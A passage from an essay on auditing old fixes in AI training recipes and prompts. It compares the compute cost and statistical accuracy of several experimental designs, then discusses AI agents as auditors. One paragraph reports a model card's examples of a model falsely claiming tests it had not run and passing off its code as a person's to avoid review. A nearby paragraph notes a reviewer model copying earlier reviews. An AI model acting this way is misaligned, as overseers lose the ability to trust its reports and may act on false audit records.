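The version that uses less compute can also miss useful fixes, because it makes only one comparison between two runs for each fix. Khatri and colleagues treat differences in the ceiling below 0.02 as noise. If all twenty fixes raised the ceiling by 0.01 each and their effects didn't overlap, every one of them would look useless, but a company that deleted them all would lower the ceiling by 0.20.

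An audit could use less compute by stopping each run early. Khatri and colleagues began with tests of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and 21 runs of 4,000 would take 84,000. They could also predict the second half of a 16,000-hour run by fitting a curve to the first 8,000 hours, so stopping there would halve the audit to 168,000 GPU-hours. Both versions would miss problems that start after the runs stop. Some of the choices they tested became unstable after about 4,000 hours. A fix that prevents such instability has no effect before then, so an audit with short runs would tend to recommend removing it.

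Removing fixes in groups takes even less compute. A company could split the twenty into four groups of five and leave out one group at a time, which takes five runs, or 80,000 GPU-hours. If the score doesn't change, all five fixes in that group are candidates for deletion. If it drops, the company splits the group and tries again. This works well when most fixes have no effect and a few matter a lot. It fails when a group contains one fix that helps and another that does equal harm, because removing both leaves the score unchanged. It can also miss two fixes that do the same job if they are in different groups.

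Statisticians have a better method for the price. In a design that Plackett and Burman published in 1946, 24 runs are enough to test up to 23 changes. Every run includes a different mixture of about half the fixes, arranged so that each fix is on in 12 runs and off in the other 12. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages. If a single run has a random error of $\sigma$, the errors compare as follows:

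$$\text{leave-one-out: } \sigma\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41\,\sigma \qquad \text{24-run design: } \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.41\,\sigma$$

The design takes 384,000 GPU-hours, only a seventh more than a test that leaves out each fix in turn. That test would need twelve copies of every run, or 252 runs in total, to be as accurate.

The balanced design can also find fixes that have the same effect. Suppose a recipe reaches 0.61 with either of two fixes or with both, but only 0.52 with neither. A leave-one-out test shows no gain from either fix, because the other is always present. In the balanced design, the average is 0.61 with the first fix and 0.565 without it, so the fix appears to add 0.045, and the company would know not to delete both.

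This design can't separate a fix's own effect from interactions between other fixes. A second set of 24 runs, with every switch reversed, separates each fix's effect from interactions between pairs, but doubles the cost to 768,000. Each run also leaves out about half the fixes, which no company would do in a recipe it shipped. If several of the missing fixes prevent crashes, many of the runs may collapse and yield very little information.

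Companies don't have to audit everything at this price. Testing a prompt with a line removed only requires generating test answers, as when Anthropic tested Claude Code's prompt line by line, so prompts are a sensible place to start. For training, a company could leave out two or three old fixes in each of the small trials it already runs for its next model. This takes longer but adds little cost. As in Stockfish, the company could also accept a small loss in performance in exchange for a simpler system.

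None of these designs helps if the audit uses the wrong test. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of requests will look useless on almost any general benchmark, and so will a fix for a dangerous answer that few users ask for. Each fix has to be tested against the fault that prompted it, and an auditor can learn what that fault was only from the record. Without a record, an auditor could run a competent experiment and still delete an important fix.

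### Will AI agents add fixes or remove them?

AI agents have made new tweaks much easier to produce. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments tried well over a thousand. They were told to raise scores, as are most people who develop models. An agent with that goal has no reason to delete a change that does nothing, let alone explain it to the next agent. Without different instructions, agents will probably add unexplained tweaks faster than people do.

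AI models could also be good auditors. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the whole advantage carried over to an audit, the leave-one-out test of twenty fixes would need the equivalent of about 146,000 GPU-hours instead of 336,000.

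That is probably too optimistic. A clever researcher saves compute by dropping unpromising ideas early, whereas showing that a fix does nothing mostly takes long runs and repetition. Agents can plan the runs, write the code and read the results with almost no staff time, but they can't make a 16,000-hour run much shorter without missing the effects that short runs don't show.

They are also much worse at judging research without running it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test with a confusingly similar name, asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. A company therefore shouldn't let an agent delete fixes just because they look pointless on a list.

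The records that agents write can also be false. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic gives examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, the model reported testing its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it reported a security issue based on a test it hadn't run. In a third, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate shortcomings, so they don't show how often such things happen. But a false audit entry of "removed this, no change" is worse than a blank one, because somebody will act on it. The software that runs the experiments should therefore save the settings and scores itself, and the agent's summary should link to them.

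Agents may be most useful for recovering the reasons behind old changes. The Claude reviewer read more internal discussion than most employees would have time for, and pointed out that the card left out problems fixed during development and the reasons for some trade-offs. But Anthropic thought the review's tone was a little too warm for the concerns it listed. When Anthropic didn't tell the reviewer to avoid earlier reviews, it found them and wrote something very similar. An agent studying old fixes could likewise repeat somebody's guess about a prompt line until it looked like a documented reason.

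Companies could test how well agents remove unnecessary fixes before letting them work on a real model. They could take a small training recipe whose fixes they understand, add five changes known to do nothing, and give an agent a fixed amount of compute to simplify it. The number of useful fixes the agent deleted would matter more than the number of useless changes it removed.
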